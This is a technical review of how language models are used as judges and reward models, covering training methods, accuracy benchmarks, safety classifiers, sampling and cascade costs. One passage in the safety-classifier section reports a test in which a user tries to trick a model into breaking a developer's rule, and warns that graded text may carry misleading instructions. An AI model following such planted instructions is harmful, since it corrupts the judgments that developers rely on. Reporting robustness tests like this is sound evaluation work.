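A reward model, like the one OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, gives each response a single number and writes no text. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number, r. They then feed it pairs of responses with a known winner and adjust the parameters to reduce

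loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, the model gives the right ranking a probability of 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 18% and the loss is 1.70, so wrongly ranked pairs change the model most.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several reward models on PPE, a benchmark of about 23,000 pairs whose labels come from users' votes or from checkable answers. Armo, an 8B reward model trained on a million pairs, picked the better response 60.9% of the time. With only a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.5% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.8%. Two 27B reward models scored 55.6% and 67.5%, so training matters as well as size. The drawback is that this kind of training teaches a model one general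 standard of quality without teaching it to apply a new rubric.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Whitehouse and colleagues' own method, J1, trains a judge to reason before it gives a verdict. It needs no human labels and no examples of good reasoning:

1. A language model produces a good and a bad response to each of 22,000 prompts. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, the bad response answers a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, it reaches a wrong answer.
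2. The judge sees each pair in both orders and makes several attempts at it, writing out its reasoning and then a verdict.
3. A program gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. To discourage position bias, it also checks whether the judge is right in both orders.
4. The training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt, and makes the text of above-average attempts more likely.

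The table shows accuracy before and after this training. On the last two benchmarks, a verdict counts only if it is correct in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25% instead of 50%.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, users' preferences | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
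| RM-Bench (subtle errors and style) | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval (constraints) | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 |

The trained 8B judge beats the untrained 70B model on RM-Bench and matches it on RewardBench, but trails it on the other four rows. The RewardBench result is slightly inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep. Training helped the 70B model almost as much, so the average gap between the two sizes across the six rows shrank only from 15 points to 13.

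It is unclear how much better the 8B judge became at spotting responses that break instructions. Its score on FollowBenchEval rose by 18 points, but on the part of PPE that uses IFEval's instructions, it rose only from 52.8% to 54.0%, where guessing scores 50%. One possible reason for the difference is that FollowBenchEval requires the same verdict in both orders, which J1 specifically rewards, while PPE uses a single order. FollowBenchEval also has only 205 pairs.

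The training method mattered as well as the data. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, used the same 22,000 pairs as J1 but learned from a fixed set of better and worse reasoning instead of from fresh attempts. At 8B, it scored 54.1% on PPE overall, compared with 59.8% for J1 and 55.5% for the untrained model.

Other researchers have varied the training method. *OpenReward* (2025) describes JudgeLRM, which adds a reward for using the right format. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a format reward but saw no noticeable improvement. *OpenReward* also reports training a judge that can use tools.

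*EvoLM* trains the model that writes the rubrics and can leave the judge unchanged. It trained its rubric writer with Qwen3 1.7B as the judge. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 39.7% with rubrics from an untrained writer and 62.4% with rubrics from the trained one. The older Mistral 7B's accuracy fell slightly on the same benchmark, from 30.1% to 28.7%, but rose on JudgeBench. Better rubrics therefore help only if the judge is good enough at applying them.

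### A 1.7B judge tuned on human scores

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, tuned a 1.7B judge that agreed with human graders much more closely than OpenAI's models did on a narrow task. People wrote 97 questions about material on the Singapore Prison Service's website, and seven small models answered each one. Expert annotators gave each of the 679 answers two sets of scores from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness, for a total of 8,148 scores.

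Wang and Lee then created variations of these examples by rewording the instructions, changing the order of the question, source text and answer, and masking some inessential words. They tuned Qwen3 1.7B to write the six scores, storing its parameters in four bits each so that it would fit on a consumer graphics card.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Unlike the basic kappa, it can handle more than two raters and treat a two-point difference as worse than a one-point difference.

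| Judge | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen3 1.7B | 0.58 |
| Tuned Qwen3 1.7B, without the variations | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 0.05 |

The lead over the best proprietary model is 0.23 in the paper's abstract but 0.33 in its results. Both figures may be too high, because Wang and Lee set aside 10% of the data for testing only after creating the variations, so the test set could include altered copies of training answers. The version without variations avoids most of this problem. Its score of 0.43 is a safer estimate and still well above GPT-5 mini's, though answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test sets.

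The comparison also favours the tuned model because it could learn how strict these annotators were. The GPT models had to infer this from the rubric, and alpha penalises a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous. Worked examples should have helped, but they lowered GPT-5.2's score, which suggests that its prompt was poor.

Wang and Lee repeated the process on a dataset of emotions in short texts. They tuned a new model, which labelled 82% of the texts correctly, against 52% for the best GPT model. The result shows that the method works on a second task, but it doesn't show that the prison-service judge could grade anything else.

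### Reading the verdict from a model's activations

A small model's activations may contain more information about a response than its written verdict does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judging requires much less capacity than writing, so a small model's activations could be enough. Their method, INSPECTOR, works as follows:

1. Llama 3 8B answers questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, scores every answer from one to five on five qualities, including logic, factual accuracy and fluency.
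2. For each quality, the researchers keep equal numbers of answers at each of the five scores.
3. A small model reads each answer inside a grading prompt but writes nothing. A program records the activations at each layer and combines them across the text, usually by averaging.
4. The program compresses each layer's result to 50 numbers and adds a few statistics, such as how widely the model spreads its attention.
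5. Simple classifiers learn to predict DeepSeek's score from these numbers. The researchers test different layers and classifiers and keep the best combination.

The table compares this with asking the same model for a written score. The task here is only to separate good answers (scored four or five) from the rest. The figures are F1 scores, weighted by class size and averaged over the five qualities.

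| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Written score | 48.5 | 55.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Activations | 73.9 | 80.4 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Written score | 50.2 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Activations | 78.1 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written score | 42.6 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations | 72.3 | 82.4 | 80.2 |

Calling every answer bad would score 45, so the Qwen models' written scores are barely useful. The activations add about 25 to 30 points for these models, and the 8B model has no advantage over the 1.7B one. On the harder task of predicting the exact score, predictions from the 1.7B model's activations scored 47 on GSM8K, 58 on MATH and 53 on GPQA, compared with 14 to 22 for its written scores.

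These results come from very small test sets. Keeping equal numbers of answers at each score discarded most of the data and left between 17 and 142 test answers for each combination of quality and dataset. The smallest set, for fluency on GSM8K, had 17 answers, so each one shifted the result by about six percentage points. The labels come from DeepSeek, so the results measure agreement with another model, not with people.

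The classifiers mostly failed on a new dataset, even though the five qualities stayed the same. The 1.7B model averaged 51 on MATH when trained on GSM8K, compared with 83 when trained on MATH itself. On GSM8K, it averaged 40 when trained on MATH, compared with 78 when trained on GSM8K. Both cross-dataset averages are close to or below the score from calling every answer bad, although Li and colleagues describe the good-or-bad version as fairly robust to such changes. The method therefore looks useful for grading large amounts of very similar material, with fresh labels for each new kind.

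### Do tuned judges work outside their training task?

Huang and colleagues tested four tuned judges on each other's tasks. The table shows two of them. When the task was to compare a pair of responses, Prometheus scored each response separately.

| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs, accuracy | PandaLM's pairs, accuracy | Prometheus's scores, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
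| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Each judge did well in its own format and much worse in the other, while GPT-4 handled both. The tuned judges also scored below the 50% expected from guessing on four sets of pairs in which the worse response looks better, for instance because it is more fluent. They were right 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

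Naming a specific criterion in the prompt made little difference in most tests. Auto-J, a 13B judge, scored 58% on factual accuracy in question answering with a prompt about facts and 60% with its usual general prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that tuned judges have lost the ability to understand instructions. But in their own tests, a safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 72% to 87% on pairs of responses that differ in safety.

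They also argue that a tuned judge is really a "task-specific classifier". To test this, they trained three models on the same data: a Vicuna model that wrote its verdict, a Vicuna model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller and doesn't generate text. All three scored between 81% and 83% on JudgeLM's test, and their verdicts were more similar to each other's than to GPT-4's.

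This experiment shows that JudgeLM's test doesn't require a large language model, but not that tuning destroyed a more general ability, because a model can have abilities that a test never uses. The results with changed prompts are better evidence of such a loss. However, Huang and colleagues mostly compared the tuned judges with GPT-4 instead of with the same models before tuning, and models from 2023 may already have been poor at following grading instructions.

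In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tuned 8B and 70B versions of Latxa, a Llama 3.1 model adapted to Basque, on Prometheus's training data in three languages. They tested the models on RECON, which GPT-4o generated in much the same way as the training data, and on FLASK, which has human scores. The table shows the English results, as correlations with the labels.

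| Judge | RECON before tuning | RECON after | FLASK before tuning | FLASK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

On familiar material, tuning made the 8B judge more accurate than the untuned 70B judge. On FLASK, tuning helped the 8B judge a little and harmed the 70B judge. The untuned 70B judge remained well ahead of both tuned judges. Although the 8B judge ranked responses better after tuning, its scores were further from people's, with the mean squared error rising from 3.2 to 3.8.

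Ready-made judges show the same pattern. Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.83 on RECON, close to GPT-5.2's 0.84, but only 0.48 on FLASK, where GPT-5.2 reached 0.68. The benchmarks differ in content and in who produced the scores, so some of the drop may be because Prometheus 2 learned GPT's idea of a good response instead of people's.

Zubiaga and colleagues found that the 70B judge gave more responses the top score with each pass over the training data. Its agreement with people improved slightly on conciseness and readability but fell on logical correctness and factual accuracy. They suggest that a small model gains from tuning because it starts with little grading ability, while a large one has more existing ability that tuning can damage.

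### Classifiers that take the criteria as input

A decision model is a classifier that can handle more than one task. It reads a response and a set of questions about it, then returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests two decision models, Jev and the Decider. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe, and the Decider is Perplexity's open-weight alternative, a tuned 27B Qwen model.

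The researchers compared the decision models with cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human labels. The data formed nine groups, so each decision model had 27 comparisons with a language model. The table shows the language models' results when they assessed one criterion at a time.

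| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which it was significantly more accurate | 4 | 8 |
| Comparisons in which it was significantly less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| Language models' cost, as a multiple of its own | 29 to 325 | 32 to 357 |
| Language models' time, as a multiple of its own | 30 to 220 | 6 to 42 |

Jev finished the whole set in 29 seconds for about six cents. When the language models assessed all the criteria together, the cost difference narrowed but remained at least 16-fold.

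The decision models and the language models made many of the same mistakes. On the wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident, the language models made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Sending a decision model's less confident verdicts to one of the cheaper language models therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

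Some of these shared mistakes may not be real mistakes. In the groups with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would lead any judge that read only the criteria to make the same errors.

These results weaken the idea that a classifier can't handle new criteria, since neither model was tuned for the study's rubrics. They are less informative about small judges, because the Decider has 27B parameters. Its training data also included labels from HelpSteer2, one of the seven benchmarks. The Decider scored 63% on HelpSteer2, the best of any judge, but always giving the same answer would have scored 60%.

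### Can a safety classifier follow a new policy?

Safety classifiers are a good test of whether a specialised judge can follow new instructions, because companies' rules differ and change. Earlier classifiers had their rules built in. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested its Llama Guard models on the same list of harmful categories.

A newer type of judge reads the policy as part of its prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, with 20B and 120B parameters, which reason about a policy that the developer writes. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

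OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy.

| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% |
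| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |

Specialised training added 11 to 14 points, while a sixfold increase in size added less than three. The tuned 20B model matched GPT-5, but OpenAI wrote the test and doesn't say whether the tuned models had seen its policies before. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a model that works from the written policy.

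The training seems to have weakened other kinds of instruction following. In one test, the developer told the model never to output a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into doing so. The 20B model resisted 66% of the time before the training and 44% after. This was a chat test, and OpenAI doesn't intend the model for chat. The result still matters for judges, because the text they grade may contain instructions meant to mislead them.

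A model can spot harmful content but still fail to follow a policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that image classifiers often recognised risky content but did not reliably change their verdict on the same image when the policy changed.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on this kind of change. The models take a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of what an AI agent did, then list the rules the agent broke. Some training examples keep the record but alter a permission or exception in the policy, so the correct verdict may change. Others keep the policy and alter what the agent did. Others still reorder and rename the rules, which should leave the verdict the same. After ordinary tuning, the models are trained with reinforcement learning, which gives full reward for the exact list of broken rules and partial reward for an overlapping list.

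The table shows how often four classifiers correctly decided whether a case contained any violation. About half the cases in each benchmark do. AdaptiveSafety is Feng and colleagues' own benchmark, and DynaBench accompanies DynaGuard, an earlier classifier that also takes policies as input.

| Classifier | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B (fixed categories) | 59.0 | 51.6 |
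| DynaGuard 4B | 67.3 | 74.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3 | 71.8 |

Qwen3Guard caught only 2% of the violations on DynaBench. AdaGuard 4B, which was trained from Qwen3Guard, scored 20 points higher there, so training on varied policies helped beyond AdaGuard's own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety. But AdaGuard leads DynaGuard 4B by 22 points on AdaptiveSafety and trails it by two on DynaBench, which suggests that much of the lead comes from familiarity with AdaptiveSafety's kind of test.

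## How much does each gain in judging accuracy cost?

Adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt is the cheapest way to make a judge more accurate. Averaging a few scores from the same judge is often the next cheapest. Thinking mode costs more and helps mainly with mathematics and code. Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge saves money only if the first judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. Panels and debates multiply the cost, and their results are mixed.

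### What does one verdict cost?

For each token it reads or writes, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A verdict therefore takes roughly

operations = 2 × active parameters × (tokens read + tokens written).

A 4B judge uses about 14 trillion operations to read a 1,500-token prompt and write a 200-token verdict, and a 14B judge uses about 48 trillion. These estimates leave out the work of relating tokens to each other, which matters more in long texts. Writing also takes longer per token than reading, because a model processes the prompt all at once but writes one token at a time.

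The memory a model needs depends on all its parameters, not only those active for each token. At the usual two bytes each, a 4B model takes up 8 GB and a 14B model 28 GB. Storing each parameter in four bits, as Wang and Lee did, cuts this to 2 GB and 7 GB. A mixture of experts such as Gemma 4 26B-A4B does about as much arithmetic per token as a 4B model but needs 52 GB at two bytes per parameter.

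For a hosted model, the user pays per token:

cost = items × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The table applies this to 10,000 responses of the same length as above. The prices come from *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026).

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | One verdict each | Eight verdicts each |
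|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $5.50 | $23.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $20.25 | $83.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $67.50 | $277.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $95.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $75.00 | $285.00 |

The figures in the last column are for a user who requests all eight verdicts in one call and pays for the prompt once, so eight verdicts cost only about four times as much as one. Eight separate calls would cost eight times as much.

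Shortening verdicts saves less than the output price alone suggests. Laddha and colleagues estimate that a ten-token verdict is nearly 800 times cheaper than one that uses the full limit of 8,192 tokens, but this ignores the cost of the prompt. With 1,500 tokens of input at GPT-5.4's prices, 10,000 responses would cost $39 to judge with the short verdict and $1,266 with the long one, a 32-fold difference. Most reasoned verdicts also stop well before the limit, which makes the usual saving smaller still.

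A cheap judge may need more items to detect the same difference between two models. The small judge in the earlier example needed about three times as many as the large one, which would use up almost all of the mini model's price advantage over the full model.

### What does averaging several scores buy?

Lail and Markham tested these models on the 1,753 items in RewardBench 2 that have one good response among four. With thinking turned off, the judge scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10. It was correct only if the good response scored higher than each of the other three. When they took several samples, they averaged the scores for each response. The table shows accuracy for the three GPT-5.4 models.

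| Samples per response | Nano | Mini | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| 8 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| 8, with a criterion | not tested | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Cost of eight samples, relative to one from the full model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

Eight samples from the nano model came within 0.3 points of the accuracy of one sample from the full model, at 40% of the cost. Eight samples from the mini model with a criterion were as accurate as eight from the full model without one, at about a quarter of the cost. Most of the gain from repeated sampling came from the first three samples. In the worked example, three samples from the mini model would cost $38, less than one from the full model, and in this test they were three points more accurate.

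The criterion was a single sentence for each benchmark category. For mathematics, Lail and Markham told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. Adding the criterion raised the full model's accuracy by 3 points with one sample, and the mini and full models' accuracy by about 2 points with eight, for almost no extra cost. Lail and Markham finalized the sentences before collecting any data, so they did not tune them to the results. But they knew each item's category, which a developer grading mixed requests would have to work out first.

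Showing the judge an already-scored example added one or two points with one sample and nothing measurable with eight.

### Why does averaging help, and where does it stop?

Averaging reduces a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. If the systematic error is b and the random error has variance σ², the expected squared error after averaging k samples is

b² + σ² / k.

If b and σ are both one point, the squared error falls from 2 with one sample to 1.125 with eight, and more samples can't bring it below 1. This fits the results for the nano model, which gained 19 points from averaging, the most of the three, but whose accuracy was levelling off nearly eight points below the mini model's.

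Averaging also breaks ties. Whole-number scoring often gives two responses the same score, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as a mistake. With the full model, ties fell from 20.4% of items with one sample to 4.5% with eight, which could account for most of the improvement. If every tie were between the good response and one other, picking between them at random would raise accuracy to about 82% with one sample and 84% with eight, so the gain from averaging would shrink from ten points to two. The true gain is probably between two and ten points, because some ties would not have included the good response.

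This may explain why averaging several verdicts helped so much less in Jayarao and colleagues' tests, where the judges gained less than two points. Those judges picked the better of two responses, so there were few ties to break. A developer who uses pairwise or pass/fail verdicts can probably expect a similarly small gain.

Eight samples still raised the full model's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% with the temperature set to 0, since hosted models can give different outputs even at that setting. Lail and Markham suggest that small rounding differences in the hardware cause this variation.

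Eight samples of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the criteria scored 85.8%, the highest in the study, at 1.3 times the baseline cost. The paper reports this as a gain of 13.5 points, but that is relative to a single sample from the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of the gain comes from changing the model. With the same criteria and number of samples, Haiku scored 2.4 points higher than Sonnet.

The price tiers of these models can't be converted to parameter counts, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the models' sizes and prices also reflect the providers' costs and margins. The study included no open-weight judges, so it doesn't show how much a 4B or 8B judge would gain. The judges were still weak on the items about precise instructions after averaging. With the criterion and eight samples, GPT-5.4 mini scored 41% and Haiku scored 68%, where guessing scores 25%.

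### Should every response get the same number of samples?

Some responses get the same score every time, while others get very different ones. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, show how to divide a fixed number of samples so that the worst error is as small as possible. If response i has variance σᵢ² and there are B samples in total, it should get

nᵢ = B × σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²).

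If ten samples are split evenly between two responses with variances of 4 and 1, their averages have variances of 0.8 and 0.2. Giving eight samples to the first response and two to the second makes both averages' variances 0.5.

Nobody knows the variances in advance, so their method first samples every response equally to estimate them. It then repeatedly samples the response whose average is most uncertain. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano on 1,000 responses, scoring four qualities separately.

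The paper reports that the method needs about half as many samples as an even split for the same worst-case error. Its table shows this in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. On correctness, for example, Llama's largest error was 0.296 points using the method with 50,000 samples, compared with 0.310 using an even split of 100,000. On helpfulness, the even split of 100,000 did better, with a largest error of 0.265 points compared with 0.314 for the method with 50,000.

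The method is also suitable only when many samples can be drawn. In these tests, it drew about 20 samples per response before it began to favour any response, while Lail and Markham got most of their gain from three. The method measures error against the judge's own long-run average, so it doesn't remove errors that the judge always makes.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies the related problem of how to divide a budget between a cheap, inaccurate rater and an expensive, accurate one, such as a person. It derives rules that keep the estimated average score unbiased and make it as precise as possible. The savings were largest when some items were much harder than others.

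### When is thinking worth the extra tokens?

Thinking raised the average accuracy of Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation, but the gain differs widely by subject. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters with thinking on and off, using RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Thinking helped most on mathematics and code, but it helped little on safety and knowledge and sometimes lowered accuracy there.

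The researchers read individual cases and found that thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, made no difference when the better response was obvious, and did harm when the judge started to consider things that didn't matter.

Laddha and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways were more accurate when they gave a quick verdict than when they reasoned first. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 were more accurate when they reasoned first, which raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on WinoGrande from 71% to 95%. But the judges were given the correct answer, so they had little to work out.

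Bi and colleagues gave their judges no reference, yet thinking mode did not consistently improve accuracy on mathematics. It lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy in two of the three branches and barely changed it in the third. Their standard prompt already asked the judge to explain its reasoning, which may have provided much of the benefit.

Since thinking helps only on some items, Zhang and colleagues trained a router, called RACER, to decide when to use it. The router is a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of the request and the two responses. Its aim is to make as many verdicts as possible correct while keeping the average cost within a budget. In simplified form, it turns thinking on when

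gain in the chance of a correct verdict > λ × extra cost.

Here λ is the minimum gain in accuracy that justifies each extra unit of computation, and it rises as the compute budget tightens. If λ is 0.05 and thinking uses three extra units, thinking is worthwhile only if it makes a correct verdict at least 15 percentage points more likely. The actual router outputs a probability of thinking instead of a yes or no.

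A router that keeps to its budget on the training data may overspend on new data. The number of tokens that thinking used, relative to a direct verdict, ranged from 3.4 times on one training set to 11.2 times on another. RACER therefore trains for a worse mix of items than the one it has. When it estimates accuracy, it gives more weight to items the judge got wrong, and when it estimates cost, it gives more weight to expensive items. The weight for cost is proportional to

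exp((c − c̄) / τ),

where c is the item's cost, c̄ is the average and τ sets how cautious the router is. With τ = 1, an item that costs one unit more than average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. In one test, the new data needed more computation than the training data. The version with this caution about cost stayed within budget but was less accurate than the others.

With a budget of four times the tokens used for direct verdicts, RACER's average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 72.2% at 1.7B, 85.8% at 4B and 90.0% at 8B. It beat the best of three other routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Part of its lead over some of them came from using more tokens. At 4B, the router that used the fewest tokens scored 84.1% with about a quarter fewer than RACER.

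The same figures give a rough estimate of how much more computation a larger judge needs. If direct verdicts are equally long at every size, moving from 1.7B to 4B multiplies computation by 2.2 and raises accuracy by 13.6 points. Moving from 4B to 8B multiplies computation by another 2.3 and raises accuracy by 4.2 points.

### Can a small judge pass the hard cases to a larger one?

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and a more expensive one regrades the cases where the first was unsure. The cost per item is

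cost of the cheap judge + share escalated × cost of the expensive judge.

In the worked example, using GPT-5.4 nano first and escalating 30% of the responses to the full model would cost $25.75, compared with $67.50 for the full model alone. The accuracy depends on whether the cheap judge's confidence is low on the responses it misjudges, because its high-confidence mistakes are not escalated and stay in the results.

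Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a cascade with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a chance of failure, δ. The method then finds a confidence threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

It sets the threshold as follows:

1. People label a few hundred pairs of responses, usually 500 in the experiments.
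2. The judge states a preference for each pair, and the method calculates a confidence.
3. Starting with a very strict threshold, the method counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with the labels. It then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that limit exceeds α.

If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts disagree with people and δ is 10%, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 15%. The threshold would therefore be acceptable for a target of 85% agreement but not 90%. Each judge in the cascade has its own threshold. If the last judge is also unsure, the pair gets no verdict.

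Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on conversations from Chatbot Arena. With a target of 80% agreement with people, the cascade judged 77.6% of the pairs and agreed with people on 80.2% of those. GPT-4 alone judged every pair and agreed with people on 77.8%. The cascade cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4. With a target of 85%, it judged 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts. The cascade met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 runs with different random splits of the data, as the choice of δ implied.

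The guarantee doesn't cover the pairs without a verdict. People also found those pairs harder, agreeing with each other 82% of the time, compared with 90% on the rest. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled pairs resemble the new ones, although the method still met its targets when the labelled responses came from different models.

The guarantee holds with any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves few pairs above the threshold. The probability that Mistral 7B assigned to its own verdict did no better than guessing. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random correct verdict above a random wrong one, was 0.46, and guessing scores 0.5. Jung and colleagues showed the judge several sets of example preferences, as if each came from a different person, and averaged its answers, which raised the AUROC to 0.63. Using five simulated people instead of one made the cascade more than four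 times as expensive but increased the share of pairs it judged by only 2.3 percentage points.

Lail and Markham measured how much the mini model's eight scores for a response varied and sent the most variable cases to the full model. This spread was also a weak signal, with an AUROC of only about 0.60. With a limited budget, their best version of this method scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight samples from the mini model alone scored 79.2% at 1.2 times. Choosing among four responses made it harder for escalation to help, because regrading only some of them rarely changed the winner.

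A more recent cascade did better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) used Jev, the commercial decision model, as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18. The cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The cost share was higher than 31% because the escalated pairs were more expensive than average for GPT-6 to judge.

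The cascade saves less when the pairs are harder to judge. On two new sets of pairs where Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade had to escalate 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. Jev's confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one (AUROC 0.76) than when both answers had the same style (0.84).

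It is unclear how well this would work with a small open judge. Li and colleagues tried eight inexpensive or open-weight models as the first judge. Only the cascade starting with Jev stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both main benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each. They also recommend checking the threshold on local data. With about 100 labelled items, choosing the threshold from a cautious estimate instead of the best guess cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

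In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cascades that began with a decision model matched the best language model at less than half its cost in seven of the data groups. The lowest cost was 5.6% of the language model's.

Newer methods extend the guarantee. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted pairwise verdicts. It measures confidence by combining the judge's results from both orders of the responses, so that position bias isn't mistaken for confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that SCOPE and the method from *Trust or Escalate* deal with preferences, not factual correctness. Its own method has the judge look up evidence before deciding when it is uncertain.

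### Do several judges do better than one?

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote among a large panel of fairly good ones would almost always be right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much shared mistakes reduce a panel's value with the effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent ones. However many judges join, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.6 here.

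Those figures come from nine large models, made by seven companies, judging whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, while judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

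A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random. But the panel costs about nine times as much as one judge. Labelling a few hundred items to find the best judge may be a better use of the money.

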